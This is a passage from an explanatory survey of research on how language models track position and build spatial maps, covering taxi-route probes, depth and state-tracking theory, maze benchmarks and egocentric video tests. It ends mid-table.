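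Vafa and colleagues also ran a probe, which identified the correct intersection for 91% to 99% of examples, compared with 10% for an untrained network. Their models apparently encoded the taxi's position but still failed the tests.

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, found the same combination in a small general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They invented a square city 100 kilometres across, with a road every kilometre and 1,024 named places. They trained the model without giving it any coordinates, first on sentences stating the distance and direction between two places, then on descriptions of shortest routes.

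After the first stage, a probe could predict a place's coordinates from the activations for its name with an average error of 1.2 kilometres, down from 39 kilometres before training. A probe could also locate the traveller after each leg of a route to within 3 kilometres on average, compared with 30 before training. Another copy, trained without the sentences about distance and direction, had an error of 4.7 kilometres, so training on routes alone was enough to produce a rough map.

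The trained model gave the exact shortest route for 84% of the new pairs of places in one test. Xia and colleagues then altered one leg partway through 10,000 routes that the model had got right. When they replaced a road with another, the model's next choice of road was correct only 12% of the time, and its routes ended 27 kilometres from the destination on average. When they reversed the direction of a leg, the next choice was correct 44% of the time, but the routes ended 56 kilometres off. The model recovered better at places where the training routes often turned. The researchers conclude that its knowledge of the roads is probably local and fragmented.

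The probe results are consistent with that. An average error of 3 kilometres is small on a map 100 kilometres wide, but with a road every kilometre, it is too large to tell which road the traveller is on. However, the model may represent the position more exactly than the probe could extract.

A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself from the moves, so researchers compare its results with those of probes on untrained networks. High average accuracy on ordinary routes is little evidence of accuracy on unusual ones. Probes cannot show that the model uses the information they find. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse how their model uses its spatial knowledge to plan a route.

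### The same taxi model, two years later

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied the random-walk taxi model and reached a different conclusion about its map. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from routes passing through it and subtracted the overall average to get a pattern specific to that intersection. Using these patterns at layer 18 of 48, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

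They then edited the model's activations to change its stored position for the taxi. They subtracted the pattern for the taxi's real intersection, added the pattern for an intersection next to the destination, and checked whether the model chose the move that would reach the destination from there. Across 200 cases, it did so 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the patterns came from random intersections and 0% without an edit. This is strong evidence that the model uses its stored position to choose turns.

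Other tests found the street layout in the model's activations. A probe given these activations and a legal move identified the next intersection 89% of the time, even at intersections left out of the probe's training. The model also stored the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this signal, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

The model seems to update a running position instead of recalculating it from the whole list of moves. Erasing its stored past positions worsened its estimate of the current position, but erasing the past moves did not.

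According to Beckmann and colleagues, the strange map comes from errors in this running position. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap within a small part of the activations. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, the pattern for another can become stronger, and the model picks a turn that is legal at that other intersection. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so many of these mix-ups still produce legal turns, and the model can then recover using its recent positions. The 4,516 intersections they studied share only 104 different sets of legal turns. The overlap in legal turns also helps explain how the model scored nearly 100% on legal turns while sometimes losing its place.

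Vafa and colleagues' map came from test routes whose endpoints were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The position signal weakened sharply at positions at least 60 moves into a route and at least 20 from the destination. These made up 0.1% of positions in training and 5.4% in the test routes.

Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position pattern after every move. The share of routes with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success in their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of position therefore accounts for some of the failures, but more than a quarter of detour routes still failed after the correction. The correction also depended on an outside program that knew where the taxi was.

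Their defence of the map applies only to the random-walk model. In the two models trained on shortest paths, the same method reliably identified only 13% and 17% of intersections, and the street probe was right less than a quarter of the time. For those models, the original conclusion of Vafa and colleagues still holds. Vafa and colleagues' own probe had scored over 90% on the same models, perhaps because they averaged over moves, which gives busy intersections more weight.

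Later studies have used the taxi routes to compare ways of training. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) adopts most of Vafa and colleagues' measures. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers improved results substantially, while making each layer wider hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrow 48-layer model with 88 million parameters (adjustable numbers) passed 78% of detour tests, while the original random-walk model, which also has 48 layers but 1.5 billion parameters, passed 63%. The larger model had an internal map about as good as the smaller one's, but lost its place three times as often.

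### Why the number of layers matters

Each layer of a transformer processes all the moves in parallel, and only the next layer can use the results. If each layer applied one move, a 48-layer model could follow only 48 moves before answering.

It is faster to merge moves before applying them. In the earlier grid route (forward 3, turn right, forward 2, turn left, forward 1), the first two moves merge into "3 ahead, then face right", and the next two into "2 ahead, then face left". Those merge into "3 ahead and 2 to the right, facing the original way". Adding the last move gives 4 ahead and 2 to the right, which is the correct answer, (2,4) facing north. Each round of merging halves the number of pieces, so 8 moves take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. Merging changes how the moves are grouped but keeps them in order.

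Merging moves is harder on a street map. "North, then east" leads to a different place from each intersection, and from some intersections the route doesn't exist, so the merged move would need an entry for every intersection.

A flat grid allows an even shorter method. The heading at any point is the number of left turns so far minus the number of right turns, keeping only the remainder after division by 4. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) describes this kind of counting as the cyclic group, in which order doesn't matter. The model then only needs to add up the steps in each compass direction. Longer routes need not require more layers, but they do require more precise numbers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that idealised transformers can solve every problem in a class that includes the wrap-around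 board, using a depth that depends on the problem and not on the length of the input.

Theorists usually study a harder task, composing permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects. The model reads a list of rearrangements and gives the final order. As with turns and steps, each one acts on the result of the last, and the sequence matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

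*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) notes that three is the smallest number of objects for which the order of rearrangements matters. With three objects, two running counts are enough to find the answer, much like the grid method. No such shortcut is known for five. Researchers have proved that every problem in a large class, including running any finite automaton, can be turned into tracking permutations of five objects, so a network that could do this for sequences of any length could in principle solve every problem in that class.

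Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) note in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that a certain kind of circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. Most theorists believe that such circuits cannot track five objects. If they are right, no such transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it for sequences of every length. This conjecture was still unproven in November 2026, and the theory of state tracking rested on it.

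Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can run any finite automaton if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. A number that grows only with the logarithm of the length adds little. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also shows that a proportional number of steps is enough for permutations of five objects. These results support writing down the pose after every move, since a few summary steps on a long route would not be enough in general.

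Adding layers is another solution. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length, as in the merging method. In their construction, 32 layers are enough for automata reading up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for about 440,000, so each doubling of the length takes four more layers. The construction shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training would find them. When the researchers trained transformers on hard automata, though, the depth the models needed also grew with the logarithm of the length.

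### The methods models learn

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, investigated which method transformers learn to track state. They trained small language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after each permutation without writing out intermediate steps.

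The researchers compared several methods the model might use, including applying the permutations one at a time, and predicted what each would look like inside the network. If a model applied one permutation per layer, the longest sequence for which a probe could recover the final order would grow by one permutation with each layer. If it merged permutations in pairs, that length would double with each layer. The probes' accuracy rose roughly as expected for merging.

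They also used activation patching, which tests whether the model uses what a probe finds. They changed the first permutation in a sequence, ran the model on it, and replaced some of the model's activations with those from the original sequence. If this restored the original answer, the replaced activations mattered. The deeper the layer, the further along the sequence they had to replace activations to restore the answer, because the early permutations had already been merged into later positions.

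The researchers found no sign of step-by-step tracking. Some models merged the permutations directly. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then used merging to find the rest of the answer. This first step needs only a few layers and rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects, but models that relied on it usually did worse on longer sequences.

Both kinds were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, but their accuracy fell steeply beyond it. The compounding formula from the grid tests predicts a gradual decline from the start, so it would badly overestimate these models on long sequences and underestimate them on short ones. Architecture and starting weights influenced which method a model learned much more than its size did. The models were small, and Li and colleagues leave open whether large language models use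 the same methods to follow a story or directions in ordinary text.

### Networks designed to track state

A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it after every piece of text, which is much closer to dead reckoning. The recurrent designs now used in language models keep these updates simple enough to process long texts in parallel, but this simplicity restricts what they can track. *M²RNN* (2026) summarises the known limits. For example, a network that multiplies its memory by the same matrix at every update cannot track permutations of five objects. Allowing negative multipliers helps, because repeatedly multiplying by −1 flips a value back and forth, as a repeated swap does.

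*Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) uses a nonlinear update that networks can still compute in parallel. On a hard task with permutations of five objects, one or two layers were enough, while the standard designs in the comparison needed more layers for longer sequences.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives the most direct comparison of transformers, a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet, and hybrids of the two. The researchers trained the models from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. On tasks that set a value, replaced it or added to it, the recurrent models stayed accurate at every length. The transformers were accurate within the training range but failed on longer sequences, though the better version stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length.

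The transformers failed at the hardest kind of update, swapping values between variables, even at the sequence lengths they had trained on. The recurrent models learned those lengths perfectly. With negative multipliers, they kept working up to about ten times the training length, but otherwise they failed as soon as sequences got longer than in training.

The advantage largely disappeared in models trained on ordinary text. The researchers tested a transformer and a hybrid with recurrent layers, both 7-billion-parameter versions of the open language model Olmo 3. Both were about 90% accurate when updates replaced values but did no better than guessing when updates swapped them.

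## Exploring mazes one step at a time

Unlike the taxi models, which learned one city from millions of routes, a general-purpose model in an unfamiliar maze has to build its map as it goes. *MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) tests this with most of the other difficulties of navigation removed. The model receives no image, and the test harness supplies its position. As with the taxi routes, there is no heading to track.

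At each step the harness sends the model a text message with its coordinates, the goal's coordinates, and how many cells it could move in each direction before hitting a wall. The message also lists every move so far, with the openings the model saw at each cell. The model replies by calling a "move" function with north, south, east or west. The first coordinate increases to the east and the second increases to the south, so (0,0) is the top-left corner.

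A run fails if the model visits any cell ten times or makes more than 3n² moves in an n×n maze, which is 75 moves in a 5×5 maze and 675 in a 15×15 one. The prompt warns the model about the ten-visit rule. Einarsson also put the task online as a game for people, *Maze Navigation Challenge*.

Einarsson generated five mazes at each size from 5×5 to 15×15, each with exactly one path from start to goal, and stopped testing a model at the first size where it failed all five. The table gives the largest size at which each model solved at least one maze, for instructions in English and in Icelandic.

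| Model | English | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15×15 | 15×15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12×12 | 8×8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11×11 | 8×8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11×11 | 8×8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8×8 | 8×8 |
| GPT-4o | 8×8 | 8×8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8×8 | 7×7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | none | none |

OpenAI's o3 solved every maze up to 15×15. In a further trial it solved a 30×30 maze and failed a 40×40 one. The two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well up to 8×8 or 9×9 and then got worse quickly. Most of the others failed completely at 9×9.

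### A loop, step by step

Every failed run ended because the model had visited one cell ten times, not because it ran out of moves. In these runs, the models tried to walk through a wall less than once on average, so they were reading the distances for their current cell correctly.

The sample prompt that Einarsson prints, from a 7×7 maze with the goal at (6,6), holds the first five moves of a run.

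| Cell | Open directions, with number of cells | Move |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | east 1 | east |
| (1,0) | west 1, south 2 | south |
| (1,1) | north 1, south 1 | south |
| (1,2) | north 2, west 1 | west |
| (0,2) | north 1, east 1, south 4 | south |
| (0,3) | north 2, south 3 | next |

The model is now at (0,3) and can go north or south. The history contains enough information to choose between them. The only untried opening behind the model leads to (0,1), which is north of (0,2). Since (0,0) had no opening to the south and (1,1) had none to the west, (0,1) has walls to its north and east. Its west side is the edge of the maze, so it must be a dead end, and the model can only reach the goal by going south.

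For example, a loop could develop from there if the model reads "north 2" and "south 3" as equally good options and goes north.

| Move | Arrives at | Visits to (0,2) so far |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | (0,2) | 2 |
| 7 | (0,1), the dead end | 2 |
| 8 | (0,2) | 3 |
| 9 | (0,3) | 3 |

At (0,3) the current readings are the same as before, so a model that decides from them alone goes north again. Each lap takes four moves and adds two visits to (0,2). The tenth visit comes on move 22, and the run ends with 125 of the 147 permitted moves unused.

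In this example the model fails to combine what it saw at different cells into a map, or to use that map when choosing a move. Dead reckoning doesn't cause the failure, because the model knows its exact coordinates throughout. Einarsson concludes that most of the models treated each decision as relatively independent, even though they had a perfect record of their path. Claude Opus 4 revisited cells about 7 times per 5×5 maze and about 69 times per 12×12 maze.

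A navigator can finish these mazes without a map. Since they contain no loops, keeping a hand on the right-hand wall always leads to the goal, and the navigator only has to remember the direction of its last move. Such an n×n maze has n² − 1 passages, and a wall-follower uses each at most twice, so it needs fewer than 2n² moves and never enters a cell more than four times. It would never break either rule, so the looping models were not following any consistent method of exploration. Finishing a maze also doesn't prove that a model has a map, although o3 probably did more than follow walls. The shortest route was 89% to 100% as long as the one o3 took, and a wall-follower would usually walk into many more dead ends.

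The harness may cause some of the looping. The sample prompt lists past positions and openings but none of the model's earlier reasoning, so a model that had worked out that (0,1) was a dead end would have to work it out again on the next move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* describes how much this can matter in a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, also played step by step. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness. Its score tripled when the harness kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed the older history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

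*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) also found that a full history is not enough. Its agents received the rules of the game and a raw list of their actions and observations, and kept no map. The paper tested only light models this way, and concluded that they can do some spatial inference internally but that this ability is very limited.

In a first-person maze, knowing the position didn't help either. *VeriWorld* (2026) compared models that received only rendered images with models that also received a log of their positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 10 of 15 mazes with or without the log when it could order several moves per call, and 1 of 9 with or without it when it ordered one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 13 of 15 in both conditions with several moves per call. With single moves it passed 4 of 9 from images alone and 2 of 9 with the log. These samples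 are small. Each run was limited to 50 calls, so a model that moved one step at a time may simply have run out. The results at least suggest that not knowing the position wasn't what held these two models back. (A maze that a walking robot had to cross using its camera comes later.)

### The drop in Icelandic

The largest mazes that Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached were three or four sizes smaller when the instructions were in Icelandic, although both languages used the same mazes. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 reached the same size in both languages. Across all the models, the difference between the languages was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but no single model's drop remained significant after Einarsson corrected for testing eight models.

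Einarsson argues that the models' spatial reasoning comes from patterns in language, and that training on less Icelandic text leaves them with weaker spatial reasoning. That is possible, but a general weakness in Icelandic would cause the same drop, and the study had no non-spatial task in Icelandic for comparison.

### Writing the whole route at once

In MazeEval, the model discovers the maze as it moves. Several other studies show the model the complete maze and ask for the whole route. This removes exploration, but the model now has to track its own position along the path it writes.

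Jiang and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and MIT, had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B move step by step through 1,050 mazes without loops. DeepSeek-V3 did best, solving 96% of 3×3 mazes but only 6% of 10×10 mazes and none that were larger. The other two models solved at most 2% at every size from 7×7 up.

On 10×10 mazes, GPT-4o correctly answered 76% of the single-skill questions about overall direction described earlier, but it solved none of the mazes.

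The researchers also classified the first mistake in each of 1,484 failed routes. Of these mistakes, 59% concerned junctions, 39% neighbouring cells and about 1% overall direction. The most common specific errors were choosing the wrong branch at the start and jumping to a cell that wasn't next to the previous one. The researchers call such a jump a teleport, and it means the model has lost track of its position. Teleports rose from 8% of moves in the smallest mazes to 38% in 20×20 mazes, while moves into walls stayed at 8% or less. Teleports can't happen in MazeEval, where the harness moves the agent and reports its position.

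Compounding, which the grid tests also showed, explains much of the collapse. At 10×10, the models chose the right branch in 48% of separate questions, and a route passed about 5.5 junctions. Multiplying gives 0.48^5.5, or about 2%, which is the success rate the researchers observed. But the models also chose worse during a route than when they answered a single question about a junction:

| Maze size | Right branch, single question | Right branch, during a route |
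|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 52% | 43% |
| 10×10 | 48% | 30% |
| 30×30 | 40% | 12% |

Jiang and colleagues take the widening gap as evidence that combining the skills over a long route adds a difficulty of its own. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. In a maze without loops, one wrong turn leads into a closed-off part of the maze, where the only way to the goal from any junction is back. A model that keeps going forward gets all of those junctions wrong because of a single mistake. The models almost always kept going, and once in a dead end, they found their way back out at most 2% of the time.

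The program that walked the corridors for GPT-4o also walked back out of dead ends automatically, which the looping models in MazeEval failed to do. With that help and a prompt saying that it was at a junction, GPT-4o solved 94% of 7×7 mazes. When the program only walked the corridors and the prompt didn't mention the junction, GPT-4o solved 8% with about the same number of calls. The researchers changed the program and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

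### The same maze in different formats

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four models the same mazes in two text formats, a list of connections such as "(0,0) <--> (0,1)" and a grid of characters with "#" for a wall and "." for an open cell. The mazes ranged from 5×5 to 9×9, with 50 at each size, and some had several possible routes. The table shows the share of routes the models got right when told to reason step by step.

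| Model | 5×5 list | 5×5 grid | 7×7 list | 7×7 grid | 9×9 list | 9×9 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

Three of the models did far better with the list. A list gives each connection in full, while in a character grid the cell below another one comes a row later in the text, so the model has to count characters to find it, which is probably harder. GPT-5-mini did about equally badly with both formats.

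The instruction to reason also mattered. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of the 5×5 lists, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 8%. The models most often failed by heading straight for the goal and ignoring the walls.

The researchers conclude that the models rely on methods tied to one format and have no general grasp of the maze. The grid scores are oddly uniform, though. At 7×7, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 16% under all three kinds of prompt, and GPT-5-mini scored between 14% and 16%. Perhaps the models all solved the same few easy mazes. The grid format or the scoring, which counted a route as correct only if it exactly matched the reference route, may also have capped every model's result. The gap between formats would then overstate the difference in ability.

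Jiang and colleagues found a similar order on small mazes. On average, the three models they tested solved 34% of the mazes from a list of open cells, 27% from a description in words, 15% from a character map and 7% from an image. The image result is hard to interpret, since DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B were released as text-only models. GPT-4o, which accepts images, solved 15% of the mazes from the list and none from the image.

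### Finding a path in an image

Newer models do much better with images. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) introduced MAZEBENCH, a set of 110 maze images from 5×5 to 20×20. The model has to say whether a path exists and, if so, give a shortest one as a list of moves. The main scores leave out ten very hard mazes.

GPT-5.5 solved 92% at low reasoning effort and 96% at medium. With reasoning off, it solved 15%, and more than half of those were nearly empty grids. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% at low effort and 29% at medium.

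The reason for Claude's low score shows up when the image is replaced with a correct text grid:

| Model, low effort | From the image | From a correct text grid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 80% |

So Claude could search for a path but often misread the image. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 read a 9×9 maze as 11×11 and then planned a 14-step route through walls. The 90% result also qualifies the previous study's findings, since it shows that a strong model can work well from a character grid.

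In its visible reasoning, Claude first wrote the maze out row by row, as "wall" or "open". It then tried paths through the written grid, backed up when it met a wall, and counted steps to compare routes. Rodríguez Salgado calls this breadth-first search (BFS) in prose, after the standard algorithm that explores a maze outwards from the start until it reaches the goal. The name doesn't quite fit, since trying one path and then another is closer to trial and error.

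Rodríguez Salgado then told models to trace the path by eye, as a person would, and not to turn the maze into a grid. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this prompt and 19 with the normal one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started mapping the rows anyway.

GPT-5.5 solved four of the ten hardest mazes, which were 20×20. Three of the four had no path, so it found only one route, of 37 steps. Only two of the six failures hit the output limit, although the study attributes the failures to searches too long for that limit. In another, the model wrongly said that no path existed. In the other three, it gave the right length but a path that the scoring rejected. The scoring accepted at most 50 shortest paths per maze, and a large maze can have more, so some of those three answers may have been correct.

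### A maze world with rules to discover

MazeBench, a test with nearly the same name, comes much closer to testing exploration. Jonathan and David Pappas built it as a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms containing 100 gems. The rooms have lifts, bridges, springs and ice, and the player has to find out how they work by trying them.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in this world with two harnesses. One was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The other, also called Schema, has the model write its understanding of the world as a program that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The harness replays the whole history through the program and reports every wrong prediction. The model can then search for a route inside the program without moving. When it carries out the route, the harness compares each result with the prediction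 and stops at the first mismatch, so the model learns about an error in its map within one move.

After 20,673 actions, GPT-6 Astra had collected 23 gems with Codex and 30 with Schema, at a similar cost. With Schema it reached 33 gems and 139 rooms after 27,819 actions. The 50 best human players collected a median of 29 gems and took 65,876 actions on average. The comparison uses only a handful of very long runs, but the gap between the harnesses widened as the runs went on. Between actions 10,000 and 20,000, the model found 13 gems with Schema and five with Codex.

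The program also preserved what the model had learned. Around action 2,600, the model worked out that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had condensed the model's context at least 20 times, the model reached a new ice maze. It added the room's layout to its program and found a 38-step route to the gem, and every step matched the prediction.

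### Does a long written search count as understanding?

Rodríguez Salgado thinks a model that understood a maze would see the path at a glance, as a person does, and wouldn't need thousands of words to find it. GPT-5.5 used about 1,100 tokens (pieces of text) for each maze it solved at low effort, and Gemini 3 Flash used about 15,000. Scores rose with the amount of reasoning, as expected from a search, and collapsed without it. Li, Zhu and colleagues add that someone who understood a maze would recognise it in either format.

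Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Claude's reasoning was visible, but for GPT-5.5 the claim rests mostly on how scores and token counts changed with effort. Rodríguez Salgado didn't time people on the mazes and lists that as future work. People may also have to trace and retrace a difficult 20×20 maze, and most would find a list of connections much harder to use than a drawing, so the models' dependence on format doesn't show that they lack spatial understanding.

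The opposite reading is that writing out a map and searching it is a good way to understand a maze, and conventional navigation software does the same thing. The map then has to be accurate, and the model has to be able to use it to answer new questions. By that standard, the program GPT-6 Astra wrote about ice is strong evidence of understanding, because it made correct predictions in a room the model had never seen. Gary Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, was pleased to see GPT-6 Astra build them. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust this ability is, and that nobody can answer it yet.

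The second reading seems more useful for navigation, as long as the map lasts beyond a single answer. Li, Zhu and colleagues asked models four questions about distances in one maze, and the last question repeated the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini worked out the answer again from scratch, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often referred back to its earlier analysis. Redoing the work is easy in a small maze that stays in view. An agent walking through a maze may not see the same part again for hundreds of moves, so it needs to keep what it has worked out. The models that looped in MazeEval went back into the same dead ends even though they had a written record of every past observation.

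## Working out one's own path from video

An agent with a camera has to work out its steps and turns from changes in the picture before it can add them up, whereas an agent that follows written moves can read them in the text.

When a camera turns, everything in view shifts by about the same angle, however far away it is, but when the camera moves, near things shift more than far ones. If it moves one metre sideways, a lamp post two metres ahead shifts by about 27° and a building 50 metres ahead by about 1°. Moving forward makes things in view grow and spread outwards.

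Video from a head-worn camera mixes head turns with the wearer's movement through space, because people look around while they walk. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, lists the large, unpredictable image motion from head turns as one of the main difficulties of such video. Some systems avoid this problem by tracking the head with motion sensors combined with SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). A general-purpose multimodal model usually gets only the frames.

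### The questions in SAW-Bench

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SAW-Bench*, tested whether models can follow the movement of the person wearing the camera. Volunteers in Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses recorded 786 short videos in plazas, car parks, lecture halls, homes and other places. They followed planned paths, such as a straight line, an L or a zigzag, so the researchers knew the true path of each walk. The 2,071 multiple-choice questions cover six tasks:

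- **Relative direction** (40% of questions): where the end of the walk lies as seen from the start, or the start as seen from the end.
- **Route shape** (26%): what shape the walk made.
- **Reverse route plan** (11%): which turns lead back to the start.
- **Self-localisation** (10%): whether the wearer is near a corner, a side or the centre of the place.
- **Spatial affordance** (8%): whether the wearer could physically do something, given the surroundings.
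- **Spatial memory** (5%): what changed between two clips of the same scene.

Li and colleagues tested 23 models, most of them on video at two frames per second, with no sound or map. Two graduate students answered the same questions with unlimited time. The table also shows GPT-5.2's results on the questions without the videos.

| Task | People | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, no video | Random guess |
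|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative direction | 89% | 41% | 26% | 23% | 26% |
| Route shape | 98% | 65% | 51% | 37% | 21% |
| Reverse route plan | 93% | 62% | 45% | 24% | 28% |
| Self-localisation | 94% | 49% | 46% | 38% | 34% |
| Spatial affordance | 79% | 71% | 63% | 54% | 56% |
| Spatial memory | 89% | 66% | 63% | 38% | 28% |
| All | 92% | 54% | 41% | 31% | 27% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score. Its gap with people was smallest on affordance, which doesn't require knowing the path, and largest on relative direction, where GPT-5.2 did no better than a random guess even with the video.

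Gemini 3 Flash did worse with more frames, scoring 54% overall at one frame per second and 49% at six. When GPT-5.2 answered only from captions it had written of the videos, it scored 31%, the same as with no video. Captions tend to leave out how the view moved.

### Scores fall after the second turn

Suppose the wearer walks forward, turns right and walks the same distance again. From the start, the end is to the front right. From the end, the start is to the back right, because that direction depends on the wearer's new heading as well as the two positions.

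Li and colleagues split the relative-direction scores by the number of turns in the walk:

| | Straight | One turn | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 71% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 55% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 40% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 90% | 9% | 28% |

People scored ten points lower on a walk with two turns than on a straight one, and Gemini 3 Flash scored more than thirty points lower. The researchers attribute the drop to heading errors that compound from one turn to the next.

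Qwen3-VL 235B probably wasn't tracking turns at all. It scored 9% on walks with one turn, far below guessing, which suggests a systematic mistake. A model that nearly always answered "front" or "back" would do well on straight walks and badly on walks with one turn, where the right answer is a diagonal.

The straight-walk scores are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so there may have been only 30 straight-walk questions. If so, GPT-5.2's apparent improvement after one turn could easily be chance.

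### Head turns mistaken for movement

The update rule for dead reckoning assumes that the agent moves in the direction it faces. A person who looks around while walking can face one way and move another, and the update has to use the direction of movement.

Suppose someone walks 20 metres due north, looking 45° to the right for the first 5 metres, 45° to the left for the next 5, and so on. The table shows their true position and the position the rule gives if it uses the camera's direction as the heading.

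| Distance walked | Camera direction | True position | Position from the camera's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | northeast | (0, 5) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| 10 m | northwest | (0, 10) | (0, 7.1) |
| 15 m | northeast | (0, 15) | (3.5, 10.6) |
| 20 m | northwest | (0, 20) | (0, 14.1) |

The recorded path is a zigzag, and it ends almost 6 metres short.

In SAW-Bench, Li and colleagues compared videos of a straight walk with the head held steady, the same walk with frequent head turns, and a real zigzag. Gemini 3 Flash called the straight walk with head turns a zigzag in 60.0% of cases, and Qwen3-VL 235B did so in 53.3%. Both models' written reasoning described the camera's rotations but counted them as changes in the camera wearer's path. The percentages would fit 9 and 8 videos out of 15, one per filming location, so the sample was probably small.

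In the table, the sideways errors cancel because the person looks left as much as right. A single glance can cause a larger error. Suppose the person walks 10 metres north, looks 90° to the right at a shop window, looks ahead again and walks another 30 metres. If the model records both rotations, its heading ends up correct. If it mistakes the glance for a turn of the body and misses the slower movement back, it records the last 30 metres as a walk east. Its estimated position is then (30, 10) instead of (0, 40), an error of 42 metres, which grows as the person keeps walking north.

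The opposite mistake also occurs. In one of the study's examples, the wearer walked a zigzag across a plaza, but none of the eight models whose answers the study prints chose "zigzag". GPT-5.2 concluded that the path was roughly straight while the head panned left and right. Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded that the wearer had stood still and looked around. The other six chose a path with right-angle turns.

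In another example, the wearer stayed in the corner of a lecture hall and only turned to look around. Gemini 3 Pro described walking along an aisle for about 12 seconds and passing an exit door. All eight models placed the wearer at the side of the room.

In a third example, the wearer walked forward on a football pitch, turned right, walked on, turned right again and walked on. Gemini 3 Flash recorded the second turn as a left. It reversed its record correctly, so its directions back were to turn around, then right, then left. The correct directions were to turn around, then left, then left. If each leg were 10 metres, the wearer would finish the walk 10 metres from the start, and Gemini's directions would lead to a point 28 metres from it.

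A compass helps less when the camera is on someone's head. On a robot with a camera fixed to its body, such as the robot dog described later, a compass reading usually gives the direction of travel too. On smart glasses it gives only the direction the head is facing, so the model still has to work out from the images which way the person is walking.

### An earlier test with maps and text

Before SAW-Bench, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, had tested what models learn about a place from a walkthrough. Their benchmark, SPACE, uses 30 simulated buildings with paintings on the walls as landmarks. After the walkthrough, the model does five large-scale tasks taken from research on people and animals:

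- It estimates the direction from one landmark to another.
- It estimates the distances between landmarks.
- It picks the correct sketch map out of four.
- It retraces the route it has seen.
- It finds a shortcut to the goal after seeing a route with detours.

The walkthrough comes as ordinary first-person video, as a series of overhead map images that each show a 2.5-metre square around the current position, or as the same maps written as grids of characters. The two overhead versions remove perspective, but the model still has to join the small squares into one map.

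The table shows GPT-4o's results. For the two walking tasks, the score is the success rate, reduced for detours, and random moves score 0. On the other tasks, random guessing scores 25%.

| Task | People, first-person | GPT-4o, first-person | GPT-4o, map images | GPT-4o, map text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
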